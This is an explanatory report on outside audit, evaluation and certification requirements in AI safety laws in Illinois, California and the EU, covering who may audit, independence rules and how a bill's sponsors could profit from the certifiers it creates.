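# Third-party audit and certification requirements in AI safety law, and conflicts of interest between certifiers and the laws' sponsors

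## What is a third-party certification requirement, and who is a bill's sponsor?

A third-party certification requirement is a legal duty on a company to let an outside body check its products or practices against stated criteria and put the result in writing. Listed companies, for example, have long had to submit their accounts to outside auditors. Since 2024, legislators in California, Illinois and the US Congress have written bills that would place a similar duty on developers of advanced AI. Such a duty also creates customers for the firms that do the checking, and the people who propose the law may own, fund, advise or later join those firms. The best-known dispute over such ties concerns SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill.

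The outside body may be an auditing firm, a university laboratory or a non-profit. "Certifier" refers to any of them where the difference does not matter.

### Why legislators want an outside check

A developer knows far more about its model than the state does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how California addresses this in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. The law leaves risk management to the companies, since they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims.

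AI systems are hard to verify. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later California bill on AI auditors by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls most AI systems "black boxes" because companies keep the design as a trade secret and outsiders often see only what a customer sees. Anyone can check whether a calculator adds two numbers correctly, but according to the committee, it is nearly impossible to work out how much weight an admissions algorithm gives to the essay and how much to the grades.

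The committee's own example comes from the 1980s, when American Airlines let other airlines use its flight-booking program. An audit found that the program put American's flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. During a congressional investigation, the airline's president did not deny this and said the preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. A company can profit from something it knows its software does, while the people who rely on the software don't know about it.

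An outsider can close that gap only under certain conditions, which the committee lists as expertise, independence, access and standards. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations, in a letter against a companion bill, called the existing AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Opponents of an audit law have a reason to stress this, but the committee drew a similar conclusion from their letter, that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit and to what standard. When so few people can do the work, some of those able to advise a legislator on an audit law are likely to be able to sell audits too.

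### First, second and third parties

Product safety has standard terms for who does a check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) generally defines the first party as the supplier or manufacturer, the second party as the purchaser or user, and the third party as an independent entity. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) defines an independent testing laboratory as one that has no interest in the product's supplier and no interest as a user of the product.

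All three kinds of check are possible in AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), which analyzes the bill of that name as it stood in April 2024, describes a first-party check. The bill required developers to certify their own compliance every year for models they could not show to be safe, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification. A hospital makes a second-party check when it tests a diagnostic model on its own past scans before buying it. SB 1047 also provided for third-party checks by having a new state office accredit outside bodies, which could then certify that developers followed the best practices and standards.

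The bill thus used "certify" for two different acts. In ANSI's *conformity assessment approaches*, only a third party can certify. A manufacturer may test and inspect its own goods, but its statement that they conform is called a declaration. The stricter usage is safer here because a company's claims about itself deserve a different amount of trust from an outsider's.

### Audit, evaluation and certification

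In an audit, an outsider makes a structured check of whether a company meets stated criteria and then signs a report. For example, SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, requires AI developers above a revenue threshold to retain an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the bill, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation, assesses the developer's internal controls and discloses conflicts of interest among the audit staff, and the lead auditor signs the report.

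An evaluation tests the AI model itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica carried out an evaluation of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. According to the committee's summary, the program gave Black people a 77% higher likelihood of reoffending than white people, even after ProPublica accounted for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. The committee lists this work among "audits", as is common, but ProPublica studied what the program did rather than whether a company complied with a rule.

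This distinction matters because a developer may follow its published safety plan exactly and pass its audit even though the plan is too weak for the model it covers. An evaluation of the model could reveal the danger, but not whether the company had kept its promises about security or staffing, which an auditor would check.

Certification goes further than either because an outside body formally states that a product, system or company meets a standard, and others may then rely on that statement without reading the evidence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes such a scheme in the bill's January 2026 version. Approved private bodies would have certified AI models that met their requirements and decertified models that did not. The legislature later dropped the plan.

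Certifiers must themselves be approved, and designation is a public authority's decision that a body is qualified to act as one. "Accreditation" and "licensing" mean much the same thing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final form of SB 813, which deals with designation, on 9 September 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate certain AI auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) based on their expertise in assessing AI risks. Designation does not certify any model, and the act does not require developers to hire an IVO. SB 813 therefore contains no certification requirement in the strict sense, though it lays the groundwork for one.

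### Five roles in any scheme

However a legislature arranges the matter, five roles need filling:

- someone writes the standard;
- someone designates the certifiers;
- someone performs the check;
- someone pays for it;
- someone acts on the result.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, shows one way to divide the roles in a certification requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the act would set developers' duties, and a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would add guidelines and voluntary standards. The Center would also license the certifiers, which the draft, like SB 813, calls IVOs. Twice a year, each large developer would hire a licensed IVO to check its compliance, presumably at the developer's expense. The Center would receive the results and could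 refer cases to the Attorney General for enforcement.

One federal office would thus take part in three of the five roles. This is fairly normal for a public agency, which does not sell the checks. The January version of SB 813 would have given private IVOs a similar combination of roles. A state commission would have designated each IVO, but the IVO would then have set the requirements, judged models against them, and granted or withdrawn the certificate. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, it could also have adopted regulations "as necessary". A body with these powers can make its own work easier, or create more of it, by changing the standard.

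The signed version of SB 813 separates the roles more, though not completely. The agency sets the criteria for designation, but an applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, so the certifier still helps write the standard. The company under assessment may pay the IVO. Under the act, a completed audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

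Someone other than the developer can pay the evaluator. In a policy framework published alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic suggested using government money or a pooled fund so that evaluators could remain financially independent of any one company.

### Author and sponsor

The five roles do not include the organisation that proposed the law, although it may have shaped all of them. In California that organisation is called the bill's sponsor, which often causes confusion because the word means something else in Congress.

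The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines the author as the member of the legislature who introduces a measure, and the sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* that, in practice, the sponsor is whoever brought the idea or the wording to the legislator who carries the bill. Legislators can also develop their own bills. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, a glossary of Sacramento terms, calls such a bill an "author-sponsored bill".

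A bill's sponsor is usually named in the bill analysis, which legislative staff prepare before a hearing or floor vote. Senate floor analyses list the sponsor on a line headed "SOURCE". For SB 813, whose author is Senator Jerry McNerney, that line reads "Fathom", an organisation that argued for the IVO model. For the California Legislature's *SB 47* (2025), a bill to audit a troubled bar examination, it reads "Author" because no outside group sponsored the bill. SB 1047 had Senator Scott Wiener as its author and three outside co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

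In Congress, a bill's sponsor is a legislator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* (2023), the senator who introduces a bill is its sole sponsor, and any other senators who sign on are cosponsors. Some cosponsors sign as a courtesy, without paying close attention to the text. In California, a co-sponsor is commonly a private group that helped develop the bill and works for its passage. The Senate's closest equivalent to a "source" line is the note "by request", which marks a bill that a senator introduces as a courtesy, such as one proposed by the President.

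The press uses both meanings. CIO Dive called McNerney the bill's sponsor when it reported the signing of SB 813, while ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* said that he authored it. A reader told that "the sponsor of SB 813" has a financial interest could therefore suspect the wrong party. From here on, "sponsor" always means the outside organisation, and "author" means the legislator.

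Sponsoring a bill is legal and routine. The "source" line publicly discloses only the sponsor's name, not its investments, its donors or its officers' other jobs. If there is a private interest in the bill, it may well lie in those undisclosed ties, with an affiliate. An affiliate is a firm or person tied to another by ownership, control, employment, a paid advisory role or major funding.

### Client conflict and sponsor conflict

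Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an honest judgement but also have a private stake in the outcome. Audit laws can create two kinds of conflict, which critics often treat as the same.

A client conflict arises when an auditor has an interest in pleasing the company it audits because that company pays it or grants it access. Suppose a developer pays a small firm for a yearly audit and decides after each one whether to renew the contract. If the firm writes a harsh report, it may lose its largest customer.

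A sponsor conflict exists when a bill's sponsor, or an affiliate of the sponsor, would sell what the bill requires others to buy. Suppose a campaign group proposes a bill requiring developers to buy yearly audits, and the group's chairman owns a third of a firm that sells them. If the bill passes, the firm gains customers whether or not the audits make anyone safer.

A client conflict can distort an audit's findings once the law is in force, whereas a sponsor conflict can distort the law while it is being written, by affecting how many audits it requires, who must be audited, and who qualifies to perform them. Fixing one conflict may not fix the other. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts over the individuals who conduct the review. The chairman's firm could meet both conditions and audit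 honestly, but still have a market because of a law that its part-owner helped write.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

A person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. The conflict is actual when the person has the private stake and the duty at the same time. The chairman has an actual conflict if he holds his shares while he negotiates the audit clause, even if he would have asked for the same clause without them.

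A conflict of interest is potential when the stake would matter only after some further event. If the firm tests ordinary software and has never audited an AI developer, the chairman's shares create a potential conflict. The conflict becomes actual if the firm decides to start auditing AI developers while he is still working on the bill.

An apparent conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would suspect from the visible facts, whether or not a conflict exists. For example, the chairman may have sold all his shares before the group began drafting, but the firm's website still lists him as a founder. Publishing the date and terms of the sale may remove the suspicion. If he sold the shares halfway through the drafting, he would still have had a conflict until the day of the sale.

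Accusers tend to treat the appearance of a conflict of interest as proof of an actual one. The accused often reply that they acted in good faith, which may be true but does not answer the charge, since a person can act in good faith and still have a conflict. SB 813 is little help in sorting such cases because it refers both to "potential conflicts of interest" and to conflicts "that impair independence" but defines neither. It leaves the Government Operations Agency to write the criteria by 1 January 2028.

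## What do AI laws require to be audited?

Illinois was the first US state to require developers of the most advanced AI to hire an outside auditor. California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires developers to use one. In the European Union, some AI products need an outside body's approval before sale, while the makers of many others may check the products themselves. The laws also differ in what the auditor examines, who may read the report and whether it counts in court.

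### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to retain an auditor every year. California and New York already had similar laws on advanced AI, but only Illinois added a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

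The auditor checks compliance with one part of the law, Section 10, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon and one that escapes its developer's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then adds and how it protects the model from theft.

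Section 10 lists the subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide how to address most of them. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the relevant tests and added the safeguards, but the law sets no threshold for judging the developer's. The auditor's recommendations also concern the policies and processes that ensure compliance.

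Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could require the auditor to examine some evidence of what the model can do, because such statements are hard to check without it. The auditor has a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. But the law does not mention a right to test the model, so the auditor may have to rely on the developer's own results. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

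On a literal reading, the yearly audit does not cover some of a developer's important duties, because they appear outside Section 10. These include reporting a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and not retaliating against employees who report dangers.

When assessing internal controls, the auditor must check whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them real power. A company may go a year without breaking its own rules only because nothing went wrong. The auditor can examine the controls to find out whether, for example, the head of safety could have delayed a release that failed its tests.

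The auditor must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, and list everyone who took part. The central judgement is whether the developer has "substantially complied", but this is less precise because the law doesn't define that phrase or "material deviations". If a developer finishes a required risk assessment two weeks after releasing a model, one auditor might record a material deviation and another might not.

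The first audit reports may take some time to appear. Illinois's framework and audit duties both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have no history of compliance with the framework rules to examine. The law also sets a date for retaining the auditor but no deadline for finishing the audit.

### Who sees the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why.

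The law lets state officials request access to the report "with redactions". The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the law does not explicitly require the developer to give that copy to the state.

Section 15 of the law suggests that the legislature expected officials to see full reports sometimes, because it exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the agency or the Attorney General holds. A developer could volunteer its copy, and the Attorney General could presumably demand one during a lawsuit. Until then, officials would have to judge the redactions mostly from the developer's explanation of them. Those redactions might cover the most useful pages, such as an auditor's finding of a serious weakness in how the company guards its models.

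### Penalties and lawsuits in Illinois

The Illinois law penalizes a company for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document or breaking its own framework, but not for a bad report by itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, with revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

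Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The published report may reveal that a developer broke its framework, which could give the Attorney General a case. The developer therefore has a financial reason to prefer mild findings, even though the law does not punish it for receiving harsh ones.

The Illinois law gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A person harmed by an AI system could bring an ordinary negligence claim and perhaps cite the published audit. Illinois left the courts to decide how much weight the audit deserves.

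### California's two laws

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Both laws use the term "covered AI audit" for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. As in the Illinois audit, the auditor looks at how the company runs itself. An IVO, however, needs expertise in AI risks that is closer to an evaluator's. Under GovBuddy's text of SB 813, an organisation can become an IVO without conducting compliance audits.

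AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register but does not itself require any audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the signed text, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit after 1 January 2029 without registering. An audit can be covered even if no other law requires it. If a developer voluntarily hired a firm to check the controls behind its SB 53 safety framework, the firm would probably have to register.

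Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must set out the scope, results and supporting documentation, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. The description of gaps could be useful to outsiders, who might otherwise assume that the auditor had seen everything. But AB 1405 does not require the company or the auditor to publish the report or send it to the state. The Government Operations Agency may obtain information when it investigates an auditor for misconduct, and the auditor must keep its records for ten years.

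The public will learn more about the auditors than about their findings. The register will list each auditor's services, certifications and standards. Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The IVO may redact this report and need not describe what it found at any company.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

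The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers a much stronger reason to seek an outside check. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", the forerunners of IVOs, to certify that developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices.

Certification would have given defendants an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves their case. If an AI product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would not have been liable unless the misconduct was intentional. *SB 813 (McNerney)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 29 April 2025, described this as near-total immunity.

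The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the March version, the pedestrian's family could have recovered nothing from the company or the software's developer. The committee also feared that companies would avoid investigating certified products so that nobody could later accuse them of causing harm on purpose.

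A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill as a flexible way to encourage AI companies to meet the latest safety standards. Since certification was voluntary, legal protection was the main reward for it. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account, and that injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards turned out to be poor. Their argument seems stronger, at least against a complete defence, because a certificate records a judgement made before the accident, while a court can also consider what the company learned afterwards.

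Senator McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful unless someone brought evidence that it had not. The presumption would have protected only the developer. In the committee's example, the family could have sued the car company under the ordinary rules, but would have needed evidence to overcome the presumption in a claim against the software's developer. A claimant in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the new clause might not have helped developers much.

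The January 2026 version contained no liability clause. CalMatters' record of SB 813 includes a later version with a much weaker clause, which remained in the signed act and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The software's developer could cite its audit, and the family could answer that the auditor missed the fault or that the developer ignored the findings.

The clause refers to whether an audit was performed and does not mention what it found. A developer might therefore try to use an audit in its defence even if the report was critical, although the other side would probably ask for the report. The clause also does not require the auditor to be an IVO.

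The act also leaves unclear which standards count. When the clause first appeared, a state commission was to publish two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for more advanced safety. The legislature later removed the commission and its standards but kept the clause, changing "a standard published" to "a standard identified" under the act. The Government Operations Agency must identify and consider existing standards as it writes the criteria for IVOs, but the act does not clearly require it to publish a list. Courts may have to decide whether an audit qualifies.

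### California's new deadlines

The two acts gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the IVO criteria and until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Newsom shortened both deadlines nine days after signing the acts. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, requires the agency to publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, and to set up the register and begin registering auditors by 1 December 2027.

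The order does not cover the ban on unregistered auditors, which is in a separate section of AB 1405 and still begins on 1 January 2029. Unless the legislature changes that date, California should have a working register for 13 months before auditors are required to join it.

Newsom may also want to make outside checks compulsory. The order asks the agency for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several changes to state law, including a requirement for large developers to host IVOs in their laboratories.

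### Other states

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, has no audit duty. A July 2025 draft would have required large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the clause before passing the bill that September. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no audit duty either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois' audit requirement as having no counterpart in either state.

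Illinois closely followed the structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet this duty by disclosing that they were hardly involved. Disclosure puts some public pressure on the company, but it creates far less certain demand for certifiers than the Illinois audit requirement does.

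In Connecticut, the IVO model takes the form of a pilot for up to five organisations.

### Federal law and the White House accord

Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's law, and a developer may then comply with the federal rules instead. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. The Illinois audit does not appear to cover incident reports, so a qualifying federal audit would be broader in that respect.

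Congress has not passed such a law. In his September order, Newsom blamed the President and congressional leaders for the lack of federal action. The twice-yearly checks in the draft Great American AI Act could meet the Illinois test if Congress adopted them, but the state agency would have to decide whether they were equivalent.

The White House has instead obtained a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

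The accord is not legally enforceable. A signatory that dismissed its auditor or refused to publish a report might embarrass itself, but the accord would give nobody grounds to sue. For the same reason, the accord is unlikely to replace the audit required by Illinois law, which accepts as a substitute only a federal document that *requires* the developer to undergo audits. Signatories that qualify as large frontier developers will therefore probably still need an Illinois audit from 2028.

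### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats many AI systems like other regulated products. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and other matters.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration, which is a first-party check. Biometric systems need an outside assessment if the provider has not fully applied recognised European standards. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual approval process, which may involve an outside body. National authorities designate these outside certifiers, which the EU calls "notified bodies".

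The assessment has a stronger legal effect than an audit in Illinois or California, because a provider cannot legally sell the system without it. But the duty has not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

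The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It requires providers of the most powerful ones to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, but does not require an outside audit. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, independent evaluators should normally test these models too. A provider may skip this outside testing if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

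In this case the evaluators test the model itself, which the Illinois law does not expressly allow an auditor to do. The provider reports on its risk assessment directly to the regulator, the EU's AI Office. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

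### The requirements compared

| Law or scheme | What the check covers | Is an outside check compulsory? | Key dates | Who sees the results | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with Section 10, and internal controls | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Audit duty from 1 January 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | Penalties for skipping the audit; no rule on its weight in lawsuits |
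| California SB 813 | An IVO's assessment of AI risks | No | IVO criteria due 1 May 2027 | No duty to publish findings | An audit to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm |
| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No, but anyone who sells such audits must register | Register due 1 December 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | The audited company | An auditor that breaks the rules may lose its registration |
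| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No set audit; developers disclose their use of outside assessors | No | In force since 2026 in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York | The public sees the disclosure | No audit to which a legal effect could attach |
| White House accord | Covers internal controls and an external auditor | No | Signed 29 September 2026 | No enforceable duty to publish | None |
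| EU rules on high-risk AI | Whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements | Only for some systems; other providers assess themselves | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Authorities can request the documentation | Condition for lawful sale |
| EU code for general-purpose models | The model's capabilities and risks | Normally, for providers that follow the voluntary code | Published July 2025; Commission can enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, through the provider's report | Helps the provider show that it complies with the AI Act |

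## Who may audit, and what independence rules apply?

A developer covered by the Illinois law will choose its own auditor without needing approval from a public office. California plans a register of AI auditors and a separate designation for experts in AI risk. The European Union has rules for the certifiers of high-risk AI and for the auditors of large online platforms. These rules deal mainly with conflicts of interest with clients, and none expressly covers a certifier that belongs to the law's sponsor.

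### Illinois sets conditions but no licence

The text the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. But there is no exam, licence or state list of qualified auditors. An accounting firm could hire two safety researchers as contractors for a small project, then cite that experience when bidding for a developer's audit. The developer would decide whether this was enough, and the Attorney General could probably challenge that decision only by suing the developer for failing to have a proper audit.

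The law is stricter about financial ties. A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, which Latham & Watkins reads as barring each from owning part of the other. An auditing start-up that accepted an investment from an AI company could not then audit that company.

The law does not define "financial interest". Read literally, the ban would disqualify a firm whose reserves include a few shares in a listed developer, although a court might ignore such a small holding. The law also leaves unclear whether shares in the developer's parent company count, because it defines "affiliate" but does not use the word in this clause. The ban applies to the auditing firm, so the law does not clearly forbid someone who personally owns shares in the developer from leading the audit, although the report must disclose that person's conflict of interest.

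The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. This rule does not stop a developer that dislikes one year's report from hiring a different firm the next year. The law also does not limit how many years a firm may audit the same developer, bar the firm from selling the developer advice, or set a waiting period before the firm's staff may go to work for the developer.

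The conditions an auditor must meet to do the work take up only a few sentences. The rules for the audit report are more detailed, and require the auditor to name its staff, disclose their conflicts and explain how it manages them. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the requirements for competence and conflict screening as detailed, which is fair only for the report.

The law penalizes only developers. If a developer hired an auditing firm that it partly owned, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had failed to get the independent audit the law requires. The firm would face no penalty under the law and could still offer its services to other developers, since Illinois has no register of auditors from which to remove it.

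### California's register and its conduct rules

Registration under AB 1405 is closer to a business listing than to a licence. The signed text, as recorded by CalMatters, requires an auditor to give its name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications it holds and a description of its services of up to 500 words. The auditor must also submit a standard operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets, that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

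The Government Operations Agency does not have to test an auditor's competence before issuing it a registration number, which the auditor must then display in its advertisements. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see the number in an advertisement may never read that statement.

The act regulates auditors more strictly once they have registered. An auditor may not conduct a covered AI audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. Unlike the Illinois law and SB 813, the act does not expressly ban contingent fees, but the general rule very likely forbids a bonus for a favourable result because it would so obviously threaten objectivity.

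An auditor may not review its own work either. If a firm designed a developer's system for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, it cannot later audit that system. The ban has no time limit, but it covers only what the firm "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the developer. A firm that trained the developer's staff in risk management might still be able to audit its security controls, unless the general rule on interests that impair independence prohibited it.

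Two further rules apply to individuals. Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in its audit. The auditor also may not assign someone to an audit if they worked for the company in the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The auditor can still carry out the audit with other staff.

The auditor must make sure that the people on an audit collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, so a team can combine an accountant with a machine-learning engineer. The agency may adopt additional professional standards on independence and competence.

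### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register, but the act treats them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they comply with their own profession's rules. Those professional rules include the California Accountancy Act and the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

There is a reasonable case for exempting accountants from a second set of rules. They already have detailed independence rules and a state board that can discipline them, and a second set could conflict with those rules without improving the audits. But the profession wrote its rules mainly for other work, and they may not require the same knowledge of AI.

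The exemption also covers any additional standards the agency may adopt, because the act lists them with the other independence rules. If the agency adopted a professional standard requiring auditors to disclose their owners, a specialist AI auditor would have to comply, but an accounting firm could say that it already satisfied the whole list. The agency might be able to use its separate power to make regulations instead.

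### How California enforces the rules

The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, including through a complaints page on its website. It can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. First it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Removal matters more than it would in Illinois because, from 2029, an unregistered auditor may not sell covered audits.

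If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the rules, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Complaints are likely to come from people inside the auditing firm, since the act does not require publication of audit reports. The act forbids auditors from preventing or punishing such complaints by their employees.

### What the legislature loosened in AB 1405

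Earlier versions of AB 1405 had simpler and, in some respects, stricter rules. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the bill as it stood in March 2026. Under that version, an auditor could not take a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit, and could not audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months.

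The legislature loosened the first bar most. Under the signed act, an auditor may not discuss a job with the company during the audit, but may start discussing one the day after it ends. A lead auditor who hopes to work for a developer therefore has a reason to make a good impression, even if she waits to mention the job until she has signed the report. A year's delay would have made the job a less certain reward, though some temptation would have remained.

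The legislature narrowed the second bar to individuals who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit, so a former salesperson at the developer can now join the audit team immediately. The change seems sensible because the old wording was hard to apply. It defined an "AI auditor" as a person, partnership or corporation, and hiring a firm might count as "employing" it. On that reading, a firm that audited a developer one year could not have done so again the next.

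The rule on financial interests changed several times. In a 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a ban on any financial interest in the audited company except one "necessary for the performance of the audit". By the time the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill, the exception covered only payment for the audit. The signed act replaced the ban with a test of whether an interest would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

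The new test is more lenient towards small shareholdings, but it covers business and personal ties that the old ban missed. For example, an auditor whose largest customer was the developer's main supplier had no financial interest in the developer under the old text, but could be disqualified under the new one. The legislature also banned auditors from reviewing their own work, though it weakened the rules on changing jobs.

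The signed act drops the March version's express ban on auditors knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, a deletion that is harder to explain. An auditor who lied would still break the duty to use objective and impartial judgement, and could face a fraud claim under other laws.

### Designation under SB 813

An auditor must convince the state of its expertise before it can become an independent verification organization (IVO). GovBuddy's text of SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and remains independent of the companies it assesses.

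The act leaves most of the detail to the agency, but it sets rules for payment. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" and may not accept terms that tie payment to the results. A ban on contingent fees alone would not stop a developer from paying five times the usual price for an assessment, which could leave the IVO keen to be hired again even if the developer promised nothing. The reference to market rates could help prevent this.

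An IVO must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the assessed company or its affiliates. This rule does not mention financial dependence, so if a small IVO earned 90% of its income from one developer, the agency would have to rely on the broader criterion that financial relationships must not affect the IVO's judgement.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They have to take account of:

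- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- poor documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The last of these matters because an IVO may hold details of a model's weaknesses that an attacker could use. A suspended IVO would lose the state's designation, but could presumably continue to sell covered audits if it remained on the AB 1405 register.

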